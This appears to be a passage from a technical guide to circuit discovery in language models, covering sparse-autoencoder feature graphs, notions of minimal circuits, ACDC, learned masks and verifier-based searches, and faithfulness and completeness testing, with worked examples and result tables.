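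Reselecting works so well because the errors come mostly from the selection, not from the predicted scores. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the model's computation between the two layers is linear, up to a constant, along the intervention. The margin graph becomes less accurate as the intervention grows. When Li ablated all 16 active features at a position in the pair at layers 3–4, its error was 0.670, slightly above the standard graph's 0.631. There is also little reason to use the margin graph for one-off questions, since running the block again is exact and took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

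Predicting activations more accurately did not make predictions of the model's output more accurate. For subject-verb agreement, Li wrote each graph's predicted layer-4 activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the intervention's true effect. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. The margin graph did worse than a baseline that always predicted no change, which had an average error of 0.237.

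In the example with A, B and C, if B's and C's directions are perpendicular, removing B's at a strength of 4.1 and adding C's at 4.0 changes the SAE's reconstruction by a vector of length 5.7. The model's own activation may hardly have moved, since B's score fell by just 0.3. The error node must therefore change by almost the opposite amount. Li's test kept the error node at its old value, so it added a large change to the model that the intervention had not caused. In the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction from entering and leaving features changed, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself.

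The same problem affects chains of features. Li followed interventions through two blocks, converting the middle layer's predicted feature changes back into an activation before continuing. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, compared with 0.053 when Li followed the activation itself through both blocks without stopping at the middle SAE. A multi-step path through a feature graph can therefore lose most of an effect if the graph omits how the error nodes respond. Marks and colleagues include edges into error nodes, while Ameisen and colleagues don't.

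The output result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, and it doesn't make the standard graph a good description of features. The margin graph is much better for finding which features an intervention switches on or off. Running the model is a better way to find out how the output changes than using either graph.

The same cutoff affects comparisons between dictionaries. Li trained SAEs from six random seeds and tried to rewrite one seed's graph using another seed's features, expressing each feature direction as a combination of a few directions from the other dictionary. On one seed's selected features, this recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. When the other seed's graph kept only its own selected features, recovery fell to 47%. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered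 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

Two graphs can thus look different because slightly different features passed the selection cutoff, even though the underlying connections are largely the same. Matching features one to one makes the graphs look even more different. Over the whole graph, it recovered 22%, compared with 57% for matching combinations of features. Only a fifth of the feature directions had a good single counterpart in the other dictionary.

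### Training for fewer connections

Ordinary dictionary training optimizes for few active features but not for few connections between them. If 100 features are active on each side of a block, all 10,000 connections between them can be non-zero, and pruning can only remove the weaker ones afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues mention newer training methods meant to make the connections themselves sparse.

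One way to do this is to train the dictionaries on both sides of a block together and add a penalty such as

$$\lambda_{\text{edge}} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial f_j^{\text{out}}}{\partial f_i^{\text{in}}} \right|$$

to the usual loss. Training then favours features that each depend on few earlier ones. The sum runs over every pair of features, but TopK makes it manageable. With $k = 32$ on both sides, at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ derivatives are non-zero at any position.

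But as with node counts, a dictionary could score well by leaving information in the error node. A fair comparison therefore requires holding the reconstruction error fixed, or at least reporting it, and counting the edges through error nodes.

Researchers can also change the language model instead of the dictionary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer positions. On ten pruned attribution graphs for tasks including identifying indirect objects and comparing numbers, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution between features, and 3.4 times fewer attention heads. In one example, five heads covered 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The resulting graphs are much easier to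 read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not do the task the same way as the original.

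## Choosing the smallest sufficient set

After ranking the candidates for a circuit by effect score, the researcher still has to choose which ones to keep. The chosen set should be small enough to interpret and still able to do the task when everything else is ablated. The researcher also has to define "smallest", because a circuit can be minimal by one definition and several times larger than necessary by another.

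### Three meanings of "minimal"

Every definition of minimality starts from a test of sufficiency, a rule that accepts or rejects a set of nodes. The rule might accept a set that keeps 90% of the model's performance, or one whose predictions stay within some tolerance of the full model's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the main senses in which an accepted set can be minimal:

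- A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest nodes of any sufficient set.
- A *subset-minimal* circuit has no sufficient proper subset, so taking nodes out of it always breaks it, however many go at once.
- A *locally minimal* circuit has no single node that the researcher can take out on its own.

A cardinally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal one is also locally minimal. Neither implication holds in reverse. Hadad and colleagues show this with a network of six nodes and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Writing $\oplus$ for "exactly one of the two is 1", the nodes compute

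$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0,$$

and the output is $v_1 \oplus v_2 \oplus \dots \oplus v_6$. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is simply $x_2$. Removing a node sets it to 0.

The first five nodes form a sufficient set, and removing any one of them changes the output on some input. The set is therefore locally minimal, even though $v_1$ alone is sufficient. The pair $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither node gives $x_2$ by itself. It is still twice the size of the cardinally minimal circuit $\{v_1\}$.

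Local minimality is the easiest of these to check. Van Breda and Acar (2026) use this notion in *Explaining the Explainer*, where they look for circuits in a transformer that writes formulas to fit data. They call a circuit minimal if removing any one component lowers performance by at least a set amount. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) define an even weaker notion, the *quasi-minimal* circuit, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. It needs only one node whose removal breaks the circuit, so the whole six-node network qualifies. Because "minimal circuit" can mean any of these, it helps to check which one a paper tested.

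### Why nobody can try every subset

Testing every set of nodes and keeping the smallest that passes would find a cardinally minimal circuit, but $n$ nodes have $2^n$ subsets. For 100 candidate features that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Limiting the size of the circuit doesn't make the search feasible, since there are about $4 \times 10^{61}$ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000.

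A search that avoids testing every set has to exploit some regularity in the test results. If only one small set passes, and sets that nearly match it score no better than any others, failed tests don't help decide which set to try next. Test results from real models are more informative than this, but nobody knows in advance how much more. Most practical procedures therefore find a reasonably small set without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

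### Keeping everything above a threshold

The procedure that needs the least compute keeps every node whose score exceeds a threshold. Marks and colleagues apply the threshold to the absolute value of each node's average estimated effect, so nodes that work against the answer can also enter the circuit. They filter the edges with a second threshold. A common variant keeps the $k$ highest-scoring nodes instead. Once the nodes are scored, selecting the circuit takes no further runs of the model, and lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of circuits, each containing the one before.

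The drawback is that each score describes a node's effect while the rest of the model is intact, whereas the circuit has to work with the rest ablated. Suppose the metric depends on two redundant features:

$$m = \min(1,\, f_1 + f_2), \qquad f_1 = f_2 = 1.$$

Zeroing either feature leaves $m$ at 1, so both have an effect of 0. A threshold drops both, and $m$ falls to 0.

The opposite happens when the task needs both features together:

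$$m = f_1 \times f_2, \qquad f_1 = f_2 = 1.$$

Zeroing either node alone lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of $-1$. Zeroing both also lowers $m$ by only 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the total effect. A threshold correctly keeps both nodes, but the scores are not shares of the model's performance, so a researcher can't rely on a rule that stops adding nodes once their scores reach 90% of the total effect.

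A limit on circuit size can also split a pair of features that only work together. Suppose the metric is $f_1 f_2 + 0.6 f_3$ and all three features are at 1. Setting each feature to zero on its own changes the metric by $-1$, $-1$ and $-0.6$ respectively. If the circuit has room for only one feature, ranking by effect size selects $f_1$ or $f_2$, which leaves the metric at 0, while keeping $f_3$ would leave it at 0.6.

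Integrated gradients avoids some of these errors when $f_1$ and $f_2$ belong to the same dictionary. It changes the two features together, so each gets a score of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ in both the redundant pair and the product. The original problem returns if the features are in different layers.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests each edge against the circuit as it stands at that moment. It compares predictions by their KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are equal. The algorithm:

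1. starts with the full graph and orders its nodes from the output back to the input;
2. takes the edges into the current node one at a time, and replaces what each edge carries with its value on the patch input;
3. measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph;
4. removes the edge permanently if this divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise restores it;
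5. moves to the next node when it has tested every edge into the current one.

With the redundant pair, ACDC removes whichever feature it tests first. It then keeps the other, because removing that one too would lower $m$ from 1 to 0. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this kind of redundancy, in which the MLP computes whether at least one of two heads is on. ACDC kept one head, ranking by importance kept neither, and a learned mask kept one head and several unnecessary nodes.

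A search for the smallest sufficient set discards backups by design, so when either of two heads is enough for the task, it keeps only one. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but it describes the mechanism poorly because it omits the other head.

Which of the two stays in the circuit depends on the order of testing. On a task where the model must continue a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they tested a layer's heads in increasing numerical order. Van Breda and Acar cite this dependence on order as a reason to search over all components at once. Their evolutionary algorithm samples many masks, scores each on performance and size, and shifts later samples towards the masks that scored best.

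ACDC's threshold also limits only the damage from each removal, not the total. With $\tau = 0.01$, ACDC would accept a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005, for a total increase of 5, which can leave the circuit's predictions unlike the model's. The metric also affects which heads ACDC finds. When Conmy and colleagues scored indirect-object circuits by logit difference, ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads, but only at very small thresholds.

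Testing every edge takes a lot of compute. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) measured how much on GPT-2 small's graph of about 32,000 edges. It compared ACDC with greedy selection by integrated-gradients scores and with a pruning policy trained by reinforcement learning on twelve tasks, which could then be applied to new ones. The table gives the number of edges each method kept to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9, with the faithfulness it reached in brackets. Faithfulness here is based on KL divergence and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a graph with every edge cut.

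| Task | ACDC | ACDC's model runs | Selection by score | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Continue a date range with a later year | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 6,590 | 700 (0.92) | 440 (0.94) |
| "A and B are opposite. A is true. B is" | 155 (0.92) | 9,782 | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |

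Selection by score needed no further runs and did nearly as well as ACDC on the date task, but it needed almost thirteen times as many edges as ACDC on the opposites task. The policy used about 2,500 runs per task, after roughly 600,000 for training, and ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of ten tasks. Part of the difference in size arose because the policy stopped at a higher faithfulness than the target required.

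Ranking edges by score can leave out edges that affect faithfulness. In each of the policy's circuits, between 30% and 50% of the edges had scores too low to enter a score-ranked circuit of the same size. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks.

ACDC needs more compute as the number of edges grows, which makes it much harder to use on features than on heads. A researcher would first need a method that uses less compute to shorten the list of feature edges.

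### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Another approach adjusts all the nodes at once. It gives each feature a mask value $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the feature's activation and 0 substitutes the replacement value $\bar f_i$:

$$\tilde f_i = \mu_i f_i + (1 - \mu_i)\,\bar f_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sigma(\beta s_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s_i$ is a number that gradient descent can change. The language model and the dictionaries stay fixed. Training minimises a loss of the form

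$$D\big(m_{\text{circuit}},\, m_{\text{model}}\big) + \lambda \sum_i \mu_i ,$$

where $D$ measures the gap between the masked model's metric and the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a feature. *Continuous sparsification* raises $\beta$ during training, so that soft masks gradually turn into yes-or-no choices. For $s_i = 0.5$, the mask is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and above 0.9999 at $\beta = 20$. For $s_i = -0.5$, it goes from 0.38 to almost 0.

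Each training step updates every mask with the others applied, so the method can account for interactions between features. For the redundant pair with masks $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the metric is $\min(1, \mu_1 + \mu_2)$, and for a small $\lambda$ any two masks that add up to 1 give the lowest loss. Keeping half of each feature therefore gives the same loss as keeping one whole feature, until the rising $\beta$ forces a choice between the two features.

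Gradient descent can still get stuck in a worse solution. For example, with the metric $m = f_1 f_2$ and the loss $|1 - m| + 0.2(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$, keeping both features gives a loss of 0.4 and dropping both gives 1. But if both masks start at 0.1, slightly raising either one improves the metric by 0.1 per unit and increases the penalty by 0.2 per unit, so both masks shrink to 0. If they start at 0.9, both grow to 1. A commenter on *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* raised a similar worry, comparing the method to lasso regression, which has the same kind of penalty. Lasso tends to pick one variable from a group of interacting variables, or to miss the group if its members matter only in combination.

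The Gemma post compares learned masks with integrated gradients in its setup of four SAEs without error nodes. In the hardest task, the prompt defines a Python dictionary of names and ages and then looks up a name. The model has to predict the age, or the start of an error message if the name is missing. Circuits from integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance. Learned masks did far better, although they needed more features than on other tasks. In a similar task, where the prompt asks for a list item at a position that may be past the list's end, the masks were more faithful at every circuit size.

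The gap was narrower for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, which even Pythia-70M can do. Learned masks still reached the same faithfulness with fewer features than integrated gradients, and they also did better on the indirect-object task. Good performance on that task required a large circuit, though, because every name needs features in all four dictionaries.

The post's explanation is that integrated gradients picks "orphaned" features, whose influence on the output passes through other features that fall below the threshold. The metric $f_1 f_2 + 0.6 f_3$ shows how this could happen. The post proposes computing integrated gradients again inside the finished circuit to look for features whose effect has vanished, but doesn't carry out this check.

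The comparison also favors the masks, because they are trained to match the model's logit difference and faithfulness is computed from that same quantity. A reader found a bug in the code that averages activations for mean ablation. The bug adds random error to the replacement values, and the reader couldn't tell how much it affected the results. Conmy and colleagues found no such advantage for a learned mask over ACDC, but these results don't contradict theirs. Their masks covered heads and MLPs, and they judged methods partly by overlap with circuits that people had found by hand.

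A more serious concern is that an optimiser may assemble a circuit the model never uses. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a trained model's weights until it could no longer do the task, then using each method to search for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's predictions. A trustworthy method should fail this search, but the learned mask partly succeeded, especially with zero ablation, and so did ranking heads by importance.

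The Gemma post gives some evidence that its masks do better than this. Removing the 55 features of one agreement circuit from the full model reduced the logit difference to 0, so the model does depend on them. Integrated gradients did as well as the masks or slightly better on this kind of test. Across ten masks trained with different values of $\lambda$, the features in the smaller circuits were also nearly always present in the larger ones. This makes it less likely that the selection is arbitrary, though runs from different starting points would test this more directly.

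### When greedy removal is enough

ACDC belongs to a family of greedy procedures that remove one element at a time and never put one back. They have trouble with parts that cancel out. Consider

$$m = 1 + a - b, \qquad a = b = 1,$$

and suppose a set is sufficient if it keeps $m$ within 0.5 of its original value of 1. Zeroing $a$ gives 0 and zeroing $b$ gives 2, so the procedure may remove neither. Zeroing both gives 1 again. The procedure stops with a two-node circuit when the task needs neither node. Real models can contain pairs like this: in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, some heads raise the correct name's score while others lower it.

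A one-sided test, which only requires $m$ to stay at or above 0.5, helps a little. With this test, the procedure can remove $b$, which raises $m$ to 2, and then $a$, which brings $m$ back to 1. But if the procedure tries $a$ first, it rejects that removal, takes out $b$, and needs a second pass to remove $a$.

The cancelling pair breaks a condition called monotonicity. A test of sufficiency is *monotonic* if adding nodes to a sufficient set always gives another sufficient set. With the two-sided test, the empty set passes, but adding $a$ gives $\{a\}$, which fails because $m$ is 2. Adding $b$ as well gives $\{a, b\}$, which passes.

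Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ends with a circuit $C$, and some proper subset $S$ of $C$ is sufficient. Pick a node in $C$ that is not in $S$. When the pass tested this node, the circuit still contained all of $C$, so removing the node would have left a circuit that contained all of $S$. By monotonicity, that circuit was sufficient, so the pass would have removed the node. This contradicts the assumption that the node is in $C$.

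Even when the test is monotonic, greedy removal may not find the smallest sufficient set. For example, suppose $m = \max(f_1,\, f_2 f_3)$, every feature starts at 1, and $m$ must stay at 1. This test is monotonic, and either $\{f_1\}$ or $\{f_2, f_3\}$ is sufficient. A greedy pass that tests $f_1$ first removes it and then has to keep $f_2$ and $f_3$.

Without monotonicity, the guarantees are weaker, and stronger ones require more tests. The number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. The search starts with the full model, which passes, and the empty set, which fails, and keeps halving the distance between a passing and a failing set until they differ by one element. For 32,000 edges, this takes about 15 tests, compared with 32,000 for a single greedy pass. Repeating the greedy pass until no single element can be removed guarantees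 local minimality, but in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the graph's size, to around a billion.

### Searches with proofs

Ordinary ablation tests are often not monotonic, so Hadad and colleagues construct one that is. To pass, a circuit must keep its output within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by a small amount per pixel. It must also do this when the nodes outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on inputs from a region at least as large.

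The second demand makes the test monotonic. Suppose a set passes for all possible values of the excluded nodes, and the researcher puts one of them back. That node now computes its own value, but the test has already covered that value, so the larger set passes too. This argument assumes that if the test takes some nodes' activations from one input and the others' from another, some input also produces that combination. This is a strong assumption, and it fails for the disc-shaped region in Grant and colleagues' example, where mixing coordinates from two natural points gave a point outside the disc.

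Sampling can't check infinitely many inputs, so Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. They join the model and a copy that contains only the circuit into one network, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They tested this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and on a network for camera images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The circuit's nodes were neurons in the MNIST model and convolutional filters in the others.

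The next table compares greedy searches that differ only in how they test a circuit across a region of inputs. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Nodes, sampled test | Robust, sampled test | Nodes, proved test | Time per circuit, proved test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
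| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit from the proved test is robust by construction. These circuits needed only about one to three extra nodes on average, but the sampled searches were faster, finishing in under half a second. These runs used zero ablation and varied only the input, so the theorem about subset-minimal circuits doesn't cover them. Hadad and colleagues ran separate experiments that imposed both demands together, as the theorem requires.

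They also have a way to look for a cardinally minimal circuit, meaning a sufficient circuit with the fewest possible nodes. A set of nodes is a *blocking set* if removing it from the full model breaks sufficiency. If the sufficiency test is monotonic, every sufficient circuit must include at least one node from each blocking set, and the smallest set of nodes that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit.

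For $m = \max(f_1, f_2 f_3)$, removing any one feature does no harm, so no blocking set has size one. Among the pairs, $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and $\{f_1, f_3\}$ are blocking sets and $\{f_2, f_3\}$ is not. Since $f_1$ belongs to both blocking sets, $\{f_1\}$ is the smallest sufficient set, regardless of the order a greedy pass would have used.

The algorithm tests removing each node alone, then every pair, and so on. After each round, it finds the smallest collection that contains at least one node from every blocking set found so far. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this collection, and if the collection is sufficient, it is the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three nodes. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller sufficient circuit exists.

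None of these proofs covers a language model, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. The search for blocking sets also scales poorly, since a graph of 100 nodes has 161,700 sets of three and one of 10,000 features has about 167 billion. For feature circuits, the theory is currently more useful for explaining why a greedy search may have kept too many features than for finding the smallest set.

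### Choosing a point on the curve of size against faithfulness

Thresholding, ACDC and learned masks each have a setting that controls the tradeoff between a circuit's size and its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves. Varying the setting gives a curve of faithfulness against size, and the researcher has to pick a point on it.

Marks and colleagues set a high threshold of 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause to limit the number of features they had to label. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It can show which features have the largest effects, but it isn't sufficient because it leaves nearly four-fifths of the performance unexplained.

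A small circuit can also look right but fail at the task. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The model's graph had 1,377 edges.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference, correct name minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
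| ACDC on logit difference, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely matches the one researchers had found by hand, but on average both score a wrong name higher than the correct one. The 98-edge circuit is the smallest in the table that scores the correct name higher. A researcher who looked only at the edge count, or only at the overlap with earlier work, would have chosen a circuit that can't do the task.

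A safer procedure is to fix a faithfulness target before the search and report the smallest circuit that meets it, as Khadka does with a target of 0.9. The target has to apply to the finished circuit, because a threshold on single nodes or edges doesn't guarantee any particular faithfulness for the whole circuit. The researcher should also measure faithfulness on prompts not used to select the circuit, as Marks and colleagues do. Otherwise the circuit may contain features that help only with the particular words in the search data.

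Methods that minimise a combined score make the trade-off between circuit size and performance explicit. Van Breda and Acar minimise the number of components plus 100 times any shortfall from their performance target, so each percentage point of accuracy below the target adds as much to the score as one extra component. The $\lambda$ of a learned mask sets a similar trade-off, but its effect depends on the scale of the metric, so the same $\lambda$ can produce very different circuits on two tasks.

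Comparing two methods over the whole curve is more informative than comparing them at any single point, because the curves can cross. On the repeated-sequence task, ACDC had a slight advantage over the other methods only for circuits with more than about 20 edges.

Once a circuit is small, further checks take little compute. Van Breda and Acar finish their evolutionary search by trying to remove each component in turn, and they rarely find one they can remove. For a circuit of 50 nodes, this takes 50 tests, and trying every pair takes another 1,225. Testing pairs is worth the extra runs because it would reveal two nodes that cancel each other out, which testing single nodes cannot do.

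## Testing the circuit

A circuit search returns a set of features whether or not the model relies on them, so the researcher has to test the set in new runs of the model. One standard score comes from ablating everything outside the circuit, and the other from ablating the circuit itself.

### Faithfulness and completeness

For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

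$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average metric, $m(C)$ is the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average with every node ablated. Suppose the metric is a logit difference, with $m(M) = 4.0$, $m(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $m(C) = 3.65$. The faithfulness is

$$\frac{3.65 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{3.15}{3.5} = 0.90.$$

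The formula subtracts $m(\varnothing)$ because a fully ablated model can still assign one answer a higher probability. Wang and colleagues scored their indirect-object circuit with the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(M)$. On these numbers, that ratio would give the circuit 0.91 but an empty circuit 0.125.

To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues compute the same ratio for the circuit's complement, which is everything left after ablating the circuit. If the complement's average metric is 0.85, the completeness score is $(0.85 - 0.5)/3.5 = 0.10$. The ideal is 0, so a lower score means a more complete circuit.

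The two scores add up to 1 here by coincidence. With the redundant pair $m = \min(1, f_1 + f_2)$ and the circuit $\{f_1\}$, both scores are 1 because either feature can do the task alone. With $m = f_1 f_2$ and the same circuit, both are 0. Each score can therefore detect a failure that the other does not.

### Scores above 1

A circuit can outperform the model it came from. If it keeps everything except a feature that lowers the logit difference by 1.4, $m(C)$ rises from 4.0 to 5.4 and the faithfulness rises to 1.4. Despite the higher score, this circuit is a worse description of the model because it lacks one of the model's mechanisms.

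In Van Breda and Acar's formula-writing transformer, a circuit of 50 components outperformed the full model on test cases that called for the logarithm. The circuit ranked the logarithm first in 66% of these cases, compared with 31% for the full model. Their accuracy-based definition of faithfulness limits the gap between circuit and model in both directions. Their logit-based definition limits only how far the circuit may fall below the model, so a circuit that greatly exceeds the model can still pass. A researcher who wants to explain the model should measure how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction.

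### Removing the same features from circuit and model

Good scores for both faithfulness and completeness can still hide a missing backup. Suppose the task needs a feature $g$ and either of two others:

$$m = g \cdot \min(1, f_1 + f_2), \qquad g = f_1 = f_2 = 1.$$

The circuit $\{g, f_1\}$ has a faithfulness of 1. Its complement, $\{f_2\}$, scores 0 because $g$ is missing. Both scores are ideal even though the circuit omits $f_2$. Removing $f_1$ from both the circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the circuit's metric falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1.

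Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same subset of it from both the circuit and the full model, then comparing the results. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies this test to a 55-feature agreement circuit, using five random subsets of 14 features. The circuit and the model ended up with similar logit differences for many of the subsets, which suggests that the search had not missed any large backup. With only five subsets, though, any given feature has a 23% chance of never being removed, in which case the test can't reveal a backup for it.

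A minimality test ablates the nodes of the isolated circuit one at a time. Its result depends on how far the circuit's performance already is from the full model's. Van Breda and Acar count a node as needed if removing it leaves the circuit at least a set distance from the full model. Suppose that distance is 0.10, the model's accuracy is 0.93 and the circuit's is 0.84. A node whose removal lowers accuracy by only 0.01 then counts as needed, because the circuit was already 0.09 below the model. Reporting the drop for each node avoids this problem.

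### Controls and new prompts

A random circuit of the same size shows how high a score size alone can produce. Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so a hundred drawn from the whole dictionary will include almost none that are active, and nearly any real circuit will score higher. A more demanding control draws only from features active on the task's prompts, with the same number from each layer as in the circuit.

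Held-out prompts test whether the circuit depends on particular words. Marks and colleagues found that early components in Pythia-70M typically handle specific tokens. Their test prompts contained words that the search prompts did not, so they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. This is a sensible way to test the grammatical part of the circuit, but it gives no evidence that the circuit's first two layers are sufficient. Van Breda and Acar searched on 100 formulas per operator and tested on 400 others.

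New templates are a harder test. If the circuit fails on one, it may have fitted accidental properties of the old template, or the model may do the task differently on the new one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each. Searching again on the new template helps distinguish these explanations. If the search finds a different circuit that works there, the first one may still be right for its own template.

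When the search used gradients to estimate effects, the faithfulness test is partly independent of those estimates because it runs the model with real ablations. The scores of individual nodes and edges are still estimates, so before claiming that one feature acts through another, the researcher should run the model with the edge between them patched.

A low faithfulness score can also come from the dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test this before looking at single features. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activation and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the SAE's reconstruction, they make two replacements:

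$$\mathbf{a} \to \hat{\mathbf{a}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{a} \to \mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{a}}] + (\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}).$$

Two replacements test whether the task depends on the features' reconstruction of the model's activations. The first keeps the reconstruction and drops the error, which is the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses. This tests whether the reconstruction is sufficient for the task. The second sets the reconstruction to its average and keeps the error, which tests whether the reconstruction is necessary. If the model still does the task after the second replacement, the error contains the information the task needs.

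Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with dictionaries they built from known labels for the indirect-object task, such as which name occurs twice. The SAE features were interpretable, but editing them controlled GPT-2 small less well than editing the labelled features. Sometimes an SAE learned only the stronger of two concepts that the model used, even when their strengths differed only slightly. A circuit search over that SAE's features cannot find the missing concept.

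### How the verdict depends on the method

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, changing one detail of the method at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
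| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |
| Average the prompts' percentages instead of their logit differences | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, so edge ablation at those positions matches their hypothesis best. The median score with that method was well over 100%. The original test, which gave 87%, left in place many connections that are unnecessary under the hypothesis, so it did not fully test the proposed circuit.

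The last row of the table matters because averaging the logit differences before dividing can give a very different score from averaging each prompt's percentage. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 in the model, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98%. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. A prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average of the percentages. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

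Averaging the logit differences first gives a more stable number, but it still hides variation between prompts. A circuit that scores 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half averages 1, even though it doesn't match the full model on any of them. For the indirect-object circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

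Average scores for SAE features can mislead, as an experiment on words that start with E shows. The prompts gave a two-billion-parameter Gemma model a few examples, such as "Mirth has the first letter: M", and ended with a word such as "Elephant". The metric was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. The experimenters scored the features of one SAE on the layer-5 residual stream by multiplying each activation by its gradient. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features scored about ten times higher than any other. A search for a very small circuit would probably keep those two and ablate the rest.

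On about 20% of the prompts, however, a feature other than the main two had the highest score. For "Env", for example, a two-feature circuit would omit the feature that contributed most. The omitted feature was rarely a near copy of either of the main two. Its cosine similarity with either of them exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of these cases, whereas nearly a quarter of all the features in the dictionary exceeded that threshold.

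The failures may occur because the model has backup features that take over when the main ones are weak, or because a specific feature, such as one for elephants, replaces the general one on certain words. The experiment tested neither explanation. The failures were also inferred from gradient scores at a single layer, without ablating anything, so the two main features might still be enough on some of these prompts. Exact ablation on each prompt would settle this. Even so, a circuit chosen from average scores can omit the most important feature for a fifth of the data, and the average would not reveal the omission.

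Even when a model's algorithm is known, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built to output the proportion of x's so far in a text. One of its edges transmits only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had graded three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used or approximated patching from another input. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for patching from another input, all three recovered it perfectly.

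### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

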